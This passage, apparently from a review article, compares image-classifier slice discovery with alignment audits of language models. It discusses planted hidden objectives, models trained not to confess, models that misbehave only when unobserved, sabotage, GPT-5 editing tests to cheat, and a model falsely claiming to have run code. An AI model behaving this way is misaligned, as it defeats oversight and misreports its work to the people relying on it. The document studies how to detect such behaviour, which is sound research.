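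The search found more than 247,000 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,000 in SDXL Turbo. These totals are less alarming than they look. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 84% of the tested pairs of one object and one attribute counted as failures, so error slices were the norm. The 80% threshold also misclassifies some slices. If a model draws an object correctly 85% of the time, a sample of 25 images will still fall below 80% about 16% of the time.

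The AI company Anthropic describes a method for language models that searches over categories of user request instead of exact wording. Across seven models and 12 principles of good character, the method found rare violations with far fewer queries than a full deployment would involve. Whether this kind of search finds a behaviour depends less on how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use than on whether the search tries the right kind of request.

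### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers also plant behaviours in language models and test whether auditors can find them. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and three identified the objective. Human teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so later studies have mostly used AI agents as auditors.

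Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, describes an agent that solved the same task in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were especially useful. Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agent, so the results may be too favourable.

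A second agent held many conversations at once to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so rarity was a problem even when researchers had specified what to look for.

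The largest comparison is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one behaviour in each, and trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so, as with precision-at-10 on a long list of groups, wrong guesses cost nothing. These are some of the results with different tools:

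| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message in varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Continuing varied opening words for a reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so the tools' advantage seems to have come from the variety of the prompts.

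This fits the prediction about absent behaviours. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found it in ordinary chat. When the target model was made to write the users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

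Agents didn't always draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook this for excessive agreement with the user. Models with altered activations often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating those faults. These errors support the prediction about fluent descriptions and resemble the students' mistaken conclusions about slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

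The agents' success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. On average across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour better resembles one that arises naturally.

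### Where the analogy breaks down

The prediction about merging has the least support. AuditBench can't test it, because each model has only one planted behaviour. On ImpossibleBench, Hodoscope's map showed several separate forms of cheating by GPT-5, such as editing the tests and adding code for special cases. This counts against the prediction, although Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how many forms the map merged or missed. Summaries of what an agent did may separate behaviours better than Domino's labels and predictions separate errors.

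Results from 2019 to 2023 may well also underestimate what is now possible. Slice discovery methods could not run follow-up tests on a classifier, while an auditing agent can form a hypothesis and test it immediately. Language models are also getting better at recognising problems. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 detected misbehaviour more accurately than o3, which did better than the older o1. But Hodoscope worked about as well with language models from 2024, so its advantage probably comes mainly from comparing groups rather than from using better models.

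In another respect, the record of slice discovery may be too optimistic a guide to language models, because a language model, unlike an image classifier, can behave well whenever someone seems to be checking. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

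*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting techniques couldn't distinguish five such models from controls. Kane and colleagues then trained each model briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of its parameters. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily than the controls did.

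The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this in their test prompts. They found that training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. It produced no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

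An auditor using this method needs to suspect a behaviour and write examples of it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The difference disappears if training changes too large or too small a share of the parameters. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.
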